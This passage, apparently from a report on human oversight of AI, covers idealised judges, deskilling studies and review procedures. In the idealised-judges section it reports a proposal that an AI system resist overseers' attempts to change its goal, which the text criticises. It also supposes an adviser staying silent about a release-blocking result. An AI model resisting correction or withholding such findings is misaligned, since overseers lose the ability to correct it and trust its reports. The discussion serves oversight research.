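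A division of the work can look sensible and still be unsafe. Saunders gives the example of splitting "What does the user want me to do?" into "What are the user's values?" and "What action is best according to those values?" If the first answer is wrong, the second step selects the best action for the wrong values, and nobody goes back to ask the user.

Saunders points out that people often count the advantages of high-bandwidth and low-bandwidth overseers together. The familiar picture of AI learning to reason from people applies to high-bandwidth overseers. Christiano's hopes for safety at large scale rest mainly on low-bandwidth overseers, where people first have to work out how to reason explicitly and the AI system then learns the result. Noticing this made Saunders more nervous about the plan, which seems reasonable. For today's overseers, the two kinds suggest a compromise in which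 most people see only what they need but somebody can still open the full record.

### Idealised judges in safe surroundings

Dai has proposed that an AI system should ultimately follow the views of *idealised judges*, hypothetical versions of people with more time, information or safety. They might be simulated people in familiar and supportive surroundings, with others for company and out of reach of powerful outsiders. Working out their views directly would take too much computation at first, so the system would begin by learning from real people. If real people later became corrupted, the system could rely instead on what the idealised judges would want.

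Rohin Shah at first trusted real people more than the idealised judges, at least about circumstances that only the real people know. He gave the example of the writer Christopher Hitchens, who thought waterboarding was an acceptable interrogation method until he went through it himself. Someone who had stayed in a safe place might never have changed their mind.

Christiano answered that idealised judges need not avoid experience, since they can choose to be waterboarded if that would improve their views. Dai agreed, and said the judges' advantage over real people is that they don't have to face strange new situations before they are ready. Shah accepted this and withdrew the claim about trusting real people more.

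The reply works only if the judges recognise which experiences they need. Hitchens agreed to be waterboarded after other people challenged him, and might not have thought of it on his own. A judge may also refuse an experience because it would be horrible, even if it is the one they most need to know about.

Shah would prefer to train real supervisors until they no longer have these weaknesses, partly because that would make AI safety much easier. Dai doubts that training can reliably stop power from corrupting the people who hold it.

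Dai's proposal also has a serious drawback. Because the system couldn't always tell when real people had become corrupted, Dai thinks it should resist their attempts to change its ultimate goal. Overseers would then lose the power to correct that goal, which is where a mistake matters most. A system that was wrong about what the idealised judges want would resist in the same way and give the same explanation.

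### Which ideal version?

Philosophers argued about idealised judges long before anyone suggested building them into AI. On one influential view, what is good for a person is whatever they would want if they were fully informed. Sobel (1994) argues in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* that this view is unworkable. A 2012 essay on the forum LessWrong, co-written by crazy88, applies four of Sobel's objections to AI.

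Sobel first asks which version of a person counts, since the ideal adviser they would become today may disagree with the one they would become in ten years. Another objection is that some lives can be understood only by living them, and living one can leave a person unable to judge another fairly, so the adviser would have to live each life, forget it, and get all the memories back at the end. But suddenly remembering a life may be nothing like living it, and the process could drive the adviser insane. An adviser who has known perfection might also decide that the real person's life is so limited that they would be better off dead.

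The LessWrong essay replies that many versions of a person could vote and bargain in a kind of parliament, so no single version would have to live every life. This deals with the disagreement between versions and with the memory loss, but not with the adviser who recommends death. And if most of a person's possible lives would drive them mad, a parliament picked at random might have a mad majority. But the essay makes the good point that a theory of what value *is* has to be right in every case, whereas a method for helping an AI system estimate what people value only has to be accurate enough.

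Connie Rosati, another philosopher, objects in *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good* that a person may not care what their ideal adviser wants. Norlin (1995) explains in a review that someone without empathy may be unmoved by an adviser who had to acquire it to understand that person's options. Rosati also argues that an adviser able to appreciate very different lives would be too changeable to have a settled preference between them. Norlin thinks this shows that such an adviser is hard to imagine, not impossible, and suggests requiring only as much information as the person could take in. That would suit a human reviewer better, but the judge would again be too limited.

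The philosopher Joe Carlsmith worries that nothing determines the correct way to idealise someone. A novel could contain no false statements or bad logic but still reliably turn altruists into egoists. Altruists who had read it would say it opened their eyes, while those who hadn't would call it brainwashing. Letting people choose their own method of reflection doesn't settle this, because they may be torn about which to choose. Letting their ideal selves choose is circular, because identifying those selves already requires a method of idealisation.

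Value corruption is defined as a change that a person would reject on careful, uninfluenced reflection. If Carlsmith is right, whether a change fits this definition will sometimes have no definite answer, but the definition can still handle clear cases. Carlsmith thinks that almost none of a person's plausible ideal selves would take up torturing cats, however much they disagreed about other things. Presumably very few of the reviewer's ideal selves would be glad to have stopped caring about the people whose data might leak. Carlsmith ends up treating ideal selves as advisers whom a person can choose to follow or ignore.

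### What isolation does to people

A simulated judge would presumably react to isolation much as a real person does. In the 1950s, psychologists at McGill University paid 22 male students $20 a day to lie in a small room wearing goggles that let in only blurred light and cuffs that limited touch. Most left within two or three days. The students had trouble concentrating, and many hallucinated. They also became easier to persuade. After hearing recorded talks arguing that ghosts and other psychic phenomena are real, they changed their views more than students who heard the same talks in normal conditions.

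This suggests that isolating a judge to protect them could backfire, because a bad argument that gets through might do more harm than it would have done outside. But the students lacked almost all sensation as well as company, and the way the experiment was presented may have caused some of their symptoms. In 1964 Martin Orne and Karl Scheibe put people in an ordinary, well-lit room for four hours. They gave some of them a panic button and an alarming consent form, and told them it was a study of sensory deprivation. Those people reported many of the same symptoms. Studies of solitary confinement in prisons disagree about how much damage it does, partly because prisoners in isolation often had more problems to begin with.

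A mock flight to Mars was closer to the conditions Dai has in mind. Six men spent 520 days in a sealed habitat in Moscow, with work to do and each other for company. They completed the mission, but four of them showed disturbed behaviour or distress. A judge who thinks for centuries would be alone, or with the same few companions, for much longer than anyone studied so far.

People with nothing wrong with them can also reason worse alone than in a group. In 1998 David Moshman and Molly Geil gave students a logic puzzle about which of four cards to turn over to test a rule. Among students who worked alone, 9% chose the right cards, compared with 75% of groups of five or six. People find faults in other people's reasoning more easily than in their own, and group members who start with different answers have something to argue about. Copies of one person would disagree much less. Christiano's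 procedure lets the judge talk to a friend, but it is always the same friend.

However, working in a group doesn't reliably make up for each person seeing only part of the evidence. In 2012 Li Lu, Connie Yuan and Poppy McLeod combined 65 studies of groups that had to choose the best option. Groups were about eight times less likely to find it when each member held only part of the evidence than when every member had all of it. Members tended to discuss what they all knew already. If one of the reviewer's colleagues knows about the lowered pass mark and another knows about the leak, they may not connect the two facts in a meeting.

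### Oversight experiments with people

Researchers can test some of these ideas without waiting for better AI. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019) proposes experiments in which people play the part of the AI systems. For example, one person might argue for a wrong answer while another tries to judge the answer. Researchers can then find out whether a way of supervising works when the adviser knows more than the judge.

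The judges in such experiments, like most people in studies of AI advice, are themselves in an artificial situation. They usually work alone for a few minutes on a subject they didn't choose, and nobody gets hurt if they are wrong. They might do better with more at stake. In Shaw and Nave's experiment, a small payment and immediate feedback roughly doubled the share of wrong advice that people rejected. But a real reviewer also faces pressure from a product team waiting for approval, which few experiments include.

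People may catch more errors in experiments than they would at work, because errors are more common in experiments. In the face experiment by Pearson and colleagues, half the labels were wrong, so participants had plenty of reason to doubt them. In 2005 Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues had people search cluttered images for a tool. People missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. A reviewer whose adviser is nearly always right is also looking for something rare, which is one reason to plant test cases in real work.

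Participants may also guess what the experiment is about. Someone who signs up for a study of AI advice could reasonably suspect that the researchers have planted mistakes, and look for them harder than they would at work. This is a mild version of the problem with the coins, because the judge is responding to the set-up as well as to the question. But a participant who concludes that nothing depends on the answer may stop trying.

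People who stand in for AI in a test may be less persuasive than AI. Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI changed people's views more than champion debaters did, mainly by making far more claims in the same conversation. A judge who resists a human adviser for 15 minutes might not resist an AI system that can produce sixty pages in that time. So a method that fails against human advisers probably isn't safe to use with AI, and one that succeeds still has to be tested on overseers doing their normal work.

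## Loss of the overseer's own skill

*Deskilling* is the loss of a person's ability to do a task because they leave it to a machine. It is a particular problem for overseers, because they may lose the ability they need to check the machine. An overseer with plenty of time, good colleagues and the full test log can still miss a data leak if they have forgotten what one looks like.

Reading logs by hand keeps a reviewer in practice and gives them feedback. For example, a reviewer who mistakes a harmless warning for a leak will usually find out when they trace it. The effort also helps them remember what they learned. A reviewer who reads an adviser's conclusions instead gets less practice, makes fewer mistakes of their own to learn from, and may get used to answers that arrive in seconds.

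*Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* defines *never-skilling* as a person never developing an ability because AI does the work that would have built it. A reviewer can also keep a skill but not use it, for example by skimming a log because they assume the adviser has already caught any problem. In all these cases the reviewer misses the leak, but the remedies differ. Someone who has stopped paying attention could improve right away, someone who is out of practice needs time to regain the skill, and someone who never learned it needs teaching.

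### Which studies can show a loss

To show that AI use weakened a skill, researchers need to know how well the same people would have done if they had never used AI. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, call the difference the *skilling effect*:

skilling effect = average result of people who had AI until now − average result of people who never had it

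Everyone takes the test without AI, and a negative number means a loss of skill. The comparison is fair only if people are randomly assigned to get the AI. A study that follows the same people before and after they use AI can't separate its effect from other changes. A survey that finds weaker skills among heavy users doesn't show whether AI weakened those skills or less skilled people use AI more.

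Many randomised trials can't measure how using AI changes people's own skill either. Some randomise decisions instead of people, so a doctor has AI for one patient but not for the next. If using AI makes the doctor's unaided work worse, the cases used for comparison get worse, and the AI looks more helpful than it is. Other trials give AI to some doctors and not to others but never take it away, so they don't test how well the first group would then work unaided. Wang and Baiocchi found that only 51 of 274 trials dealt with repeated exposure. They propose giving some people AI throughout and others none, while the rest start or stop using it at different times.

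### Colonoscopy with the AI switched off

The best-known evidence of deskilling comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In late 2021, four Polish centres introduced an AI system that marks suspicious spots on the screen, and they used it on some days but not others. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk et al., 2025) compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the system was introduced and the three months after. It covered 1,443 such examinations by 19 doctors, who had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. The share in which they found at least one adenoma or cancer fell from 28.4% to 22.4%.

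*Brainrot* (2026) treats this result as showing that AI harmed the doctors' abilities. After AI was introduced, chance decided which examinations used it, but the fall from 28.4% to 22.4% is a before-and-after comparison, and other things changed between the two periods. The centres did 1,382 colonoscopies in the second period, up from 795 in the first, because Poland had suspended its screening programme and the centres took more patients from waiting lists. The study has no data on how long the doctors spent looking. Adjusting for patients' age and sex didn't remove the drop. However, *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) points out that the doctors found about as many advanced adenomas per examination as before, which is hard to explain if they had lost skill.

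Another result suggests that something other than lost skill was involved. In the second period, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of the examinations that used AI, which is still below the 28.4% in the first period, without AI. This difference could be due to chance. If it is real, either the doctors lost more skill in three months than the AI could make up for, or their patients or working conditions had changed. The second explanation seems more likely because the doctors had an average of 28 years' experience.

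Budzyń and colleagues suggest that the doctors became less motivated, focused and responsible when the AI was off. If so, they still had the skill but weren't fully using it.

Newer studies have not found the same drop. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. The six experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 28.3% of examinations before they had AI, 26.7% with it and 27.2% afterwards. The rate for the seven less experienced doctors rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with AI, then fell to 36.3% without it. But some of those with low detection rates did few examinations in the last phase, and once the researchers allowed for differences between doctors, there was no significant change from the first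 phase to the last. The study had no group that worked without AI throughout, and its results are also compatible with a fall of about five percentage points among the experienced doctors.

Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish effect may be temporary, because the doctors' unaided work got worse while they were still using AI on other days. *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025), a three-year Japanese study, makes this explanation less convincing. The hospital put AI in half of its examination rooms, and detection without AI did not decline while AI was in use in the other rooms. The colonoscopy studies therefore provide little evidence of a large, lasting loss of skill, although none of them can rule out a smaller one.

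### Learning a new programming library

A randomised trial from Anthropic's fellows programme provides stronger evidence, but about never-skilling. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) asked 52 programmers to complete two tasks with Trio, a programming library none of them had used. A randomly chosen half could ask a chatbot for help, including complete solutions. Everyone then took a quiz without AI. Those who had used AI scored on average 4.15 points lower out of 27, and were not significantly faster at the tasks.

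The gap was largest on questions about finding and diagnosing errors in code, which are closest to an overseer's work. The median programmer with AI ran into one error during the tasks, compared with three for the median programmer without it. Fixing those errors probably taught the programmers without AI something that the others missed.

Quiz scores seemed to depend a lot on how people used the AI. Groups that asked it conceptual questions or had it explain its code averaged 65% to 86%, while groups that left the coding or debugging to it averaged 24% to 39%. The lowest-scoring group was four people who repeatedly asked the AI to fix or check their code. But each group had only two to seven people, and they chose how to use the AI, so better programmers may simply have chosen better habits.

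Participants took the quiz right after a session of about an hour, and they earned a flat fee however much they learned. Programmers who needed Trio for their jobs might have gone back and studied it.

### Giving up sooner

AI can also make people less willing to keep trying. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three randomised experiments with 1,222 people. Some solved fraction problems or reading questions with GPT-5 available, while others worked alone. The researchers then removed the AI without warning and gave everyone the same three final problems, which they could skip.

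| Experiment | People analysed | Solved: after AI / never had AI | Skipped: after AI / never had AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions | 305 | 57% / 74% | 20% / 11% |
| Fractions, with a test beforehand | 585 | 71% / 77% | 10% / 7% |
| Reading | 168 | 76% / 89% | 8% / 1% |

The first experiment probably exaggerates the effect. It excluded people who solved fewer than three of the practice problems, but the AI could help weak participants solve enough to stay in. The second experiment avoided this by testing people before they had any AI. The gap in problems solved shrank from 17 points to 6, and the difference in skipping was no longer statistically significant.

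These experiments show an immediate drop in performance, not a lasting loss of skill, because Liu and colleagues didn't test anyone hours or days later. Adults are unlikely to forget how fractions work after ten minutes of using a chatbot. The people with AI missed some practice, and they may have been annoyed when the AI was taken away, or less inclined to make an effort since their pay didn't depend on their answers.

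Longer studies have often lacked a comparison group. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) describes a study in which people's accuracy on new items, measured just after they had used AI, declined over several weeks. Everyone in the study used AI, so the decline may have occurred only because the later items were harder. The paper also describes another study in which AI helped people immediately and left no detectable loss of skill.

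### The essay-writing study

*Your Brain on ChatGPT* (2025), by Nataliya Kosmyna and colleagues at the MIT Media Lab, attracted far more attention than any of these experiments. Fifty-four people wrote essays with ChatGPT, with a search engine or with neither, while scalp sensors recorded their brain activity. The ChatGPT group showed the weakest connectivity between brain regions. In the first session, 83% of them couldn't correctly quote from the essay they had just written, compared with 11% in each of the other groups.

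Only 18 people returned for a fourth session, in which nine of the ChatGPT users wrote without it. Their brain connectivity was weaker than that of people who had practised without tools, which the researchers interpreted as a sign of "cognitive debt". However, the nine were writing unaided for the first time in the study, while the comparison group had already done so three times. Others have also criticised the small sample, the analysis of the brain recordings and inconsistencies in the reporting.

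Even a perfect recording of brain activity wouldn't measure writing skill. People who let ChatGPT do part of the writing would presumably show less brain activity and remember less of the text, whether or not they could still write well alone. The study is reasonable evidence that they put in less effort, but very weak evidence that they lost writing skill.

### AI that teaches, and skills nobody needs

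AI tools can be designed so that they don't leave people less able. *The enrichment paradox* (2026) describes a trial in which high-school students who practised mathematics with ordinary GPT-4 scored 17% lower on exams taken without it. A version that gave hints instead of answers eliminated this decline. *Designing Against Deskilling* (Maier, Schwabe and colleagues, 2026) reports that students who used the ordinary version didn't notice they had learned less.

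Some AI tutors improve learning rather than just preventing its loss. Maier and colleagues cite a study in which 194 Harvard physics students took one lesson with an AI tutor designed around good teaching practice and another in a class that used active learning. The students learned about twice as much with the tutor. Maier and colleagues also cite evidence that AI-written mathematics hints can teach as well as a human tutor's.

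Maier and colleagues ran an experiment in which 704 people practised fractions. Some received feedback on how much help they had requested and what this meant for their learning. The feedback roughly halved the odds of asking for a complete answer and raised the odds of success on a later test without AI by about 50%. Awarding more points for independent work made no detectable difference. De Jong (2026) warns in *Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement* that people may come to depend on such prompts too, and reflect only when they receive one.

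Some skills can be lost without harm. Shen and Tamkin left code-writing questions out of their quiz because programmers can easily correct small mistakes with AI or a web search. A skill seems safe to lose if nobody will have to do the task without the machine and nobody needs the skill to check the machine's work. Long division meets both conditions for most people, since calculators rarely fail and a rough estimate will reveal a typing mistake. Reading test logs does not meet the second, because overseers need that skill to check the machine's work.

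The skills people will need for checking can be hard to predict. Liu and colleagues point out that a calculator can do fractions, but a student who never masters them will struggle with algebra. Reading ordinary transcripts is dull, and an adviser can do it faster, but it may also teach reviewers a skill they need later, by showing them what normal behaviour looks like so that they can recognise when something is wrong.

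### Out of practice when it matters

As an adviser improves, its reviewer sees fewer errors and gets less practice at catching them. Suppose that 100 of every 1,000 reports contain a serious error, and the reviewer catches and learns from 50 of them but misses the other 50. Now suppose the adviser improves until only 10 reports in 1,000 contain an error, and the reviewer gets so out of practice that they catch only one. Only 9 errors now get through instead of 50, even though the reviewer has lost most of their skill.

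The adviser's error rate may rise again, perhaps because its developers have replaced the model or because it is testing an unfamiliar kind of system. If the rate returned to 100 in 1,000, the reviewer would now miss 90 errors instead of 50. Human review is partly a safeguard against such a rise, and a company that looks only at how many errors get through in normal times wouldn't notice that the safeguard had weakened. When a reviewer catches fewer errors, it also takes fewer wrong rejections for their overrides to do more harm than good.

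None of the studies above measured whether people lose the ability to catch rare errors. The Polish doctors found cancer in 6 of 795 unaided examinations before they began using AI and in 8 of 648 afterwards, too few cases to reveal even a large change in how well they spotted it. A company would have the same difficulty assessing its reviewers, since it might see only a few serious errors a year and never learn about some that the reviewers missed.

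Ordinary work has never provided much practice with rare events, though. Most airline pilots will never have an engine fail in flight, so they practise for it in simulators. AI could similarly produce hundreds of realistic logs with known leaks for reviewers to practise on, and a new reviewer might then see more leaks in a week than a veteran had seen in years. This would help only if the invented leaks were enough like real ones.

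New reviewers may need such training most, because many of today's reviewers learned to read logs before they had an adviser. If a company replaces 15% of its reviewers each year, only 44% of the original group will remain after five years. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) argues that the data that companies collect on AI use show much more clearly how people use the skills they already have than whether newcomers are developing any.

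The work that newcomers produce with AI may not show this either. In *When the Scaffold Stays On*, Yao (2026) followed 10,419 competitive programmers from 2018 to 2025 and points out that two of them can produce the same work with AI while having very different skills. The results suggest that in-person contests that ban AI tend to admit people who used it alongside practice and exclude those who used it instead of practice. Yao didn't control how anyone used AI, so other differences between the programmers could explain the pattern. A similar problem could easily arise with reviewers. If nearly every report deserves approval, a newcomer who has never read a raw log will make almost the same decisions as a veteran, and their employer will have little reason to think either is better at the job.

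## Decision procedures that preserve independent judgement

What a reviewer reads first can influence their judgement, however skilled they are. A decision procedure sets what reviewers see, in what order, and what happens if they disagree with the adviser. Companies can change a procedure faster than they can train people. Researchers have tested several procedures, and most reduce one kind of error but increase another.

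The usual procedure is to show a person the AI's recommendation and let them decide. In 2024 Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone combined the results of 106 experiments on people working with AI. People with AI help generally did better than people alone, but on average they did worse than the better of the two alone, by about 0.23 standard deviations. The combination tended to beat the better of the two when the people were more accurate than the AI on their own, and to do worse when the AI was more accurate. The experiments were published between 2020 and 2023 and used older AI systems, but better systems make it more common for the AI to be more accurate than the person, which is when the combination tended to do worse.

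### Deciding before seeing the advice

*Cognitive forcing* makes a person think about a problem before they can accept an answer. Doctors and pilots do this with checklists and planned pauses. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested it with AI advice. Participants looked at photographs of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate, and chose a similar-tasting replacement. A simulated AI suggested answers and explained them, but misidentified the ingredient in a quarter of the questions.

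Some people saw the AI's suggestion immediately. Others used one of three forcing designs, in which they had to answer first and could then revise, had to click to see the suggestion, or had to wait 30 seconds for it. When the AI picked the wrong ingredient, people followed it in 64% of answers if the suggestion appeared immediately and in 48% under the forcing designs. The share of right answers on these questions was 8% with immediate suggestions and 27% with forcing. People without AI got 49% right, so forcing recovered only about half of the lost accuracy.

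Across all questions, people picked the right ingredient 57% of the time with forcing and 56% without it. These averages imply that forcing lowered their accuracy by roughly five percentage points on the questions where the AI was right. People also found the forcing designs more complex. Buçinca and colleagues pooled the three designs and found no significant differences between them, so the experiment doesn't show that answering first works by itself.

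Later research applies the idea to longer output. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026), 214 people reviewed an AI system's plans for writing tasks. Before judging the resulting draft, some answered questions about the plan's hidden assumptions, some about what would happen if a key step changed, some both sets, and some neither. The questions about assumptions reduced over-reliance most, without adding mental effort. Using both sets may have been no help or even harmful. Participants thought the what-if questions were more helpful than the questions about assumptions, so a company that chose a procedure by surveying its reviewers might pick the wrong one.

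Forcing can also backfire. *Who Does What?* (2026) cites work in which forcing may have worsened automation bias, and mentions alert fatigue among doctors. A reviewer who has to answer the same questions about every report would probably start answering them by rote.

Before opening the sixty-page report, our reviewer can list the tests a sound report should contain and the results that would stop the release. A verdict at that stage would be a guess, because they have seen no evidence. In the planning experiments by Colombatto and colleagues, people who started without the AI's plan supplied more of the steps missing from that plan. Writing the list first might preserve some of that advantage.

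### Advice on request, or only on disagreement

An AI adviser can also withhold its advice until someone needs it. In *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*, Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026) asked people whether two photographs showed the same man. The AI judged 92.5% of the pairs correctly.

In the first experiment, 80 people either saw the AI's answer next to every pair or could ask for it. When they could ask, they did so in 27% of cases, and they followed advice they had asked for more readily than advice that appeared automatically. This helped when the advice was right but did not protect them when the advice was wrong. Overall accuracy was about the same under both procedures. People presumably ask when they are unsure, which is also when they are least able to spot a mistake.

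In another experiment, 86 people decided first and saw the AI's answer only if it differed from theirs. They could then change their minds.

| Share of all decisions | Advice shown immediately | Advice shown only on disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Person rejected right advice | 5.6% | 4.0% |
| Person followed wrong advice | 2.1% | 0.9% |
| Person made the AI's mistake without seeing its answer | Not applicable | 1.9% |
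| Correct overall | 92.3% | 93.2% |

The second procedure was slightly more accurate than the AI alone, though the difference between the two procedures wasn't statistically significant. Once people had committed to a correct answer, they kept it 84% of the time when the AI contradicted them.

This procedure is weak when the person and the AI make the same mistake (third row), because no disagreement appears and nobody looks again. The second and third rows add up to 2.8% of cases in which the final decision repeated the AI's mistake, compared with 2.1% when everyone saw the advice immediately. That is a worse result for an overseer whose main job is to catch the AI's errors. But each block of 40 pairs contained only three AI errors, so these figures rest on few cases.

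### Where to look and what to do

Advice can direct a person's attention without giving them an answer. In an article for the business schools Wharton and INSEAD, Poulidis, Ge and colleagues describe an experiment with about 300 chess players from 55 countries, including 36 with master titles. In some games, an AI tool showed players the best move at critical moments. In others, it only flagged the moment as critical. They also played without help.

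Players did better with either kind of signal than with none. Seeing the best move helped more at that moment, but players then made more mistakes and took longer over the following moves. Poulidis and colleagues call this the "uncharted waters" effect and think that being told the move interrupted players' thinking and reduced their effort, leaving them less prepared for the next moves. An alert without a move led players to think harder, and they also played better afterwards. For expert players, alerts provided more than 70% of the benefit of being told the move. Weaker players gained less from alerts.

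An AI adviser may identify the important findings in a test log less reliably than a chess program identifies the critical moments in a game, and a reviewer who reads only what the adviser flags will miss anything it overlooks. The reviewer could ask the adviser which findings to read first, without its opinion of them, and also read a few others chosen at random.

### Warnings about error

A warning is the easiest of these procedures to add, since it takes only a sentence or two on the screen. Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, tested warnings in three experiments. Participants imagined they were clinicians and classified pictures of tissue by whether dark or light cells were more common. An AI system helped with 60 pictures and gave wrong advice on 10 of them, all with the same mix of cells. Participants then classified 25 more pictures without the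 AI.

In the first experiment, some of the 175 students read that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong, and others read that 80% were correct. The other two experiments, with 198 and 243 people, used a general warning that AI can be biased and make mistakes. The table shows how often people misclassified the type of picture that the AI got wrong.

| Experiment and warning | With AI: warned / not warned | Later, without AI: warned / not warned |
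|---|---|---|
| 1: "20% wrong" | 13% / 29% | 7% / 19% |
| 2: general warning | 17% / 30% | 14% / 28% |
| 3: general warning | 32% / 35% | 15% / 24% |

In the third experiment, people who never had AI misclassified only 4% of such pictures in the first phase. People with AI made about eight times as many of these errors, and the warning did almost nothing while the AI was on. Vicente and Matute argue that the warning still helped later, because the unwarned group's results then differed significantly from those of people who never had AI, and the warned group's did not. This is weak evidence, because the warned and unwarned groups did not differ significantly from each other.

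The two wordings in the first experiment didn't produce significantly different results. People who read that 80% of the recommendations were correct made errors on 20% of these pictures while they had the AI, a rate between those of the other two groups.

Unwarned participants in that experiment estimated that the AI was wrong 22% of the time, when the true figure was 17%. They had noticed that it made mistakes but still followed much of its wrong advice. A warning gives people an average error rate, but to reject wrong advice they also need to know which answers are wrong.

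### Explanations and evidence

Vicente and Matute point out that the 2024 meta-analysis found no significant effect of explanations on how well people and AI did together, although many developers hope that explanations will help people find an adviser's mistakes. Explanations can help if checking the AI's answer is easy compared with solving the problem alone, a condition that *Trusting the Tool* (2026) takes from earlier research. For example, a reviewer can quickly check an explanation that points to the exact log entry where confidential data appeared, but checking one that argues from the overall pattern of results may take as long as the original analysis did.

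A clear explanation may also misrepresent how the system reached its answer. Sun (2026) warns in the thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* that readers may then have unjustified confidence in the explanation.

The evidence itself may be more useful. In *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026), 208 people checked factual claims with an AI system that judged each claim true or false. Participants could use its verdict or say that the claim needed more research. One group saw reasons for the verdict, another saw reasons for the AI's uncertainty, and a third saw only the verdict and a certainty score. Everyone could open two evidence documents in the same window.

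People used 73% of the right verdicts and 36% of the wrong ones, and the type of explanation made no significant difference. Among people given no explanation, 83% opened both documents for every claim, compared with 55% to 57% of those given explanations. People seem to have treated the explanation partly as a substitute for reading the evidence.

Even so, they read far more than people usually do. Warren and colleagues cite earlier studies in which only 10% to 28% of people followed links to outside sources. Putting evidence one click away seems worthwhile, but this experiment can't show how much it improves decisions, because every participant had it. The researchers had also chosen two documents for each claim, and reading those is much easier than searching a long test log.

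### Advisers that abstain when unsure

An adviser could also decline to answer when it is likely to be wrong. Suppose it makes 100 mistakes in 1,000 answers, and withholding 100 answers removes 60 of those mistakes. It then gives 900 answers with 40 mistakes, so its accuracy rises from 90% to 95.6%. The overseer has to decide the other 100 cases without advice, and these are probably harder than average.

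The gain from withholding advice depends on how people react when they receive none. In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026) had 455 people make eight financial decisions. The AI adviser withheld advice on two randomly chosen decisions for some participants and always gave advice to the rest. Everyone received advice on the last two decisions, which the researchers used to measure acceptance.

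People who considered themselves financially skilled accepted 53% of this advice when the adviser had sometimes abstained, compared with 38% when it hadn't. Everyone else accepted 68% and 73% respectively, but that difference wasn't statistically significant. The people who considered themselves skilled also reported less mental effort with the abstaining adviser, perhaps because they were less tired of comparing its advice with their own views.

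All of the advice was right, so the experiment did not test whether experts would resist wrong advice. If abstention makes experts more receptive in general, it could also lead them to accept more mistakes. The researchers chose at random when the adviser would abstain, so people could not infer from its silence how hard a question was. An adviser working for the product team could stay silent about the one result that would stop the release. A message such as "I could not tell whether this leak was real" would at least give the reviewer something to investigate.

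### Judging separately

All of these procedures leave a person to decide whether to accept the adviser's answer, which people do badly. *Independent aggregation* avoids that step. The person and the AI answer without seeing each other's answers, and a rule combines the results. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) studies a version called the hybrid confirmation tree. If the person and the AI agree, their answer stands. If they disagree, a second person, who also hasn't seen any AI advice, breaks the tie.

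Suppose an adviser answers 90% of 1,000 yes-or-no questions correctly, each of two people answers 80% correctly, and their errors are unrelated. The first person and the adviser agree on the right answer 720 times and on the wrong answer 20 times. They disagree on the other 260 questions, which go to the second person, who gets 208 right. The total is 928 right answers, compared with 900 for the adviser alone and 800 for either person alone.

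If the first person instead sees the adviser's answers and copies half of them, the number of correct decisions falls to 914, and the procedure corrects 32 of the adviser's 100 mistakes instead of 64. If the first person copies every answer, no disagreements reach the second person. The number of correct decisions is then 900 and none of the adviser's mistakes are corrected, but the company would still record human approval for all 1,000 decisions.

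In general, if each person is right with probability *h* and the adviser with probability *p*, the procedure is right with probability

*hp* + *h*²(1 − *p*) + *h*(1 − *h*)*p*

The first term covers agreement on the right answer. The second covers two people correctly overruling the adviser, and the third covers the second person siding with the adviser against a mistaken colleague.

The procedure overrules the adviser only when both people separately reach the other answer. This happens to a share *h*² of its wrong answers and (1 − *h*)² of its right ones. Putting these into the break-even formula *c*/(*c* + *f*), the procedure beats the adviser alone as long as

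*p* < *h*² / [*h*² + (1 − *h*)²]

For two people who are each right 80% of the time, the limit is 94%, compared with 80% for one such person who always follows their own judgement. If each is right 90% of the time, the two-person limit rises to 98.8%. A second independent opinion therefore keeps human judgement useful for longer as AI improves, though not indefinitely.

### What happened with real judgements

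Berger and colleagues applied the hybrid confirmation tree to 10 existing datasets with more than 41,000 judgements. The tasks included diagnosing skin cancer, spotting fake videos and predicting whether offenders would be arrested again. The researchers paired answers from people who had worked without AI, then compared the results with those of people who had seen AI advice. The tree was more accurate in all 10 datasets, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points.

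On average, the AI was right 77% of the time. The reported averages allow a rough calculation of how often each procedure overruled it.

| Procedure | Wrong AI answers overruled | Right AI answers overruled | Break-even accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person sees AI advice and decides | 45% | 18% | 72% |
| Person and AI judge separately, second person breaks ties | 27% | 8% | 77% |

By this calculation, people who saw advice were right about 74% of the time and the tree about 77%, roughly the same as the AI alone. The tree did better mainly because it overruled fewer of the AI's right answers. But it also corrected fewer of the AI's mistakes, and correcting mistakes matters more to someone whose job is to prevent a dangerous release.

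The simple model underestimates those mistakes because it assumes errors are unrelated. In the real data, the same cases tended to be hard for both people and AI. In about 10% of cases, the first person and the AI agreed on a wrong answer, so the second person never saw the case. When the first person correctly disagreed with the AI, the second person backed them only 47% of the time.

A company could keep the separate judgements but require more testing whenever they differ, instead of asking someone to break the tie. In the example with 1,000 questions, 20 wrong answers would then get through instead of 72, but 260 decisions would be delayed. That would be far too many for code changes but might be acceptable for releasing a model that can't be withdrawn afterwards. Berger and colleagues did not test this rule.

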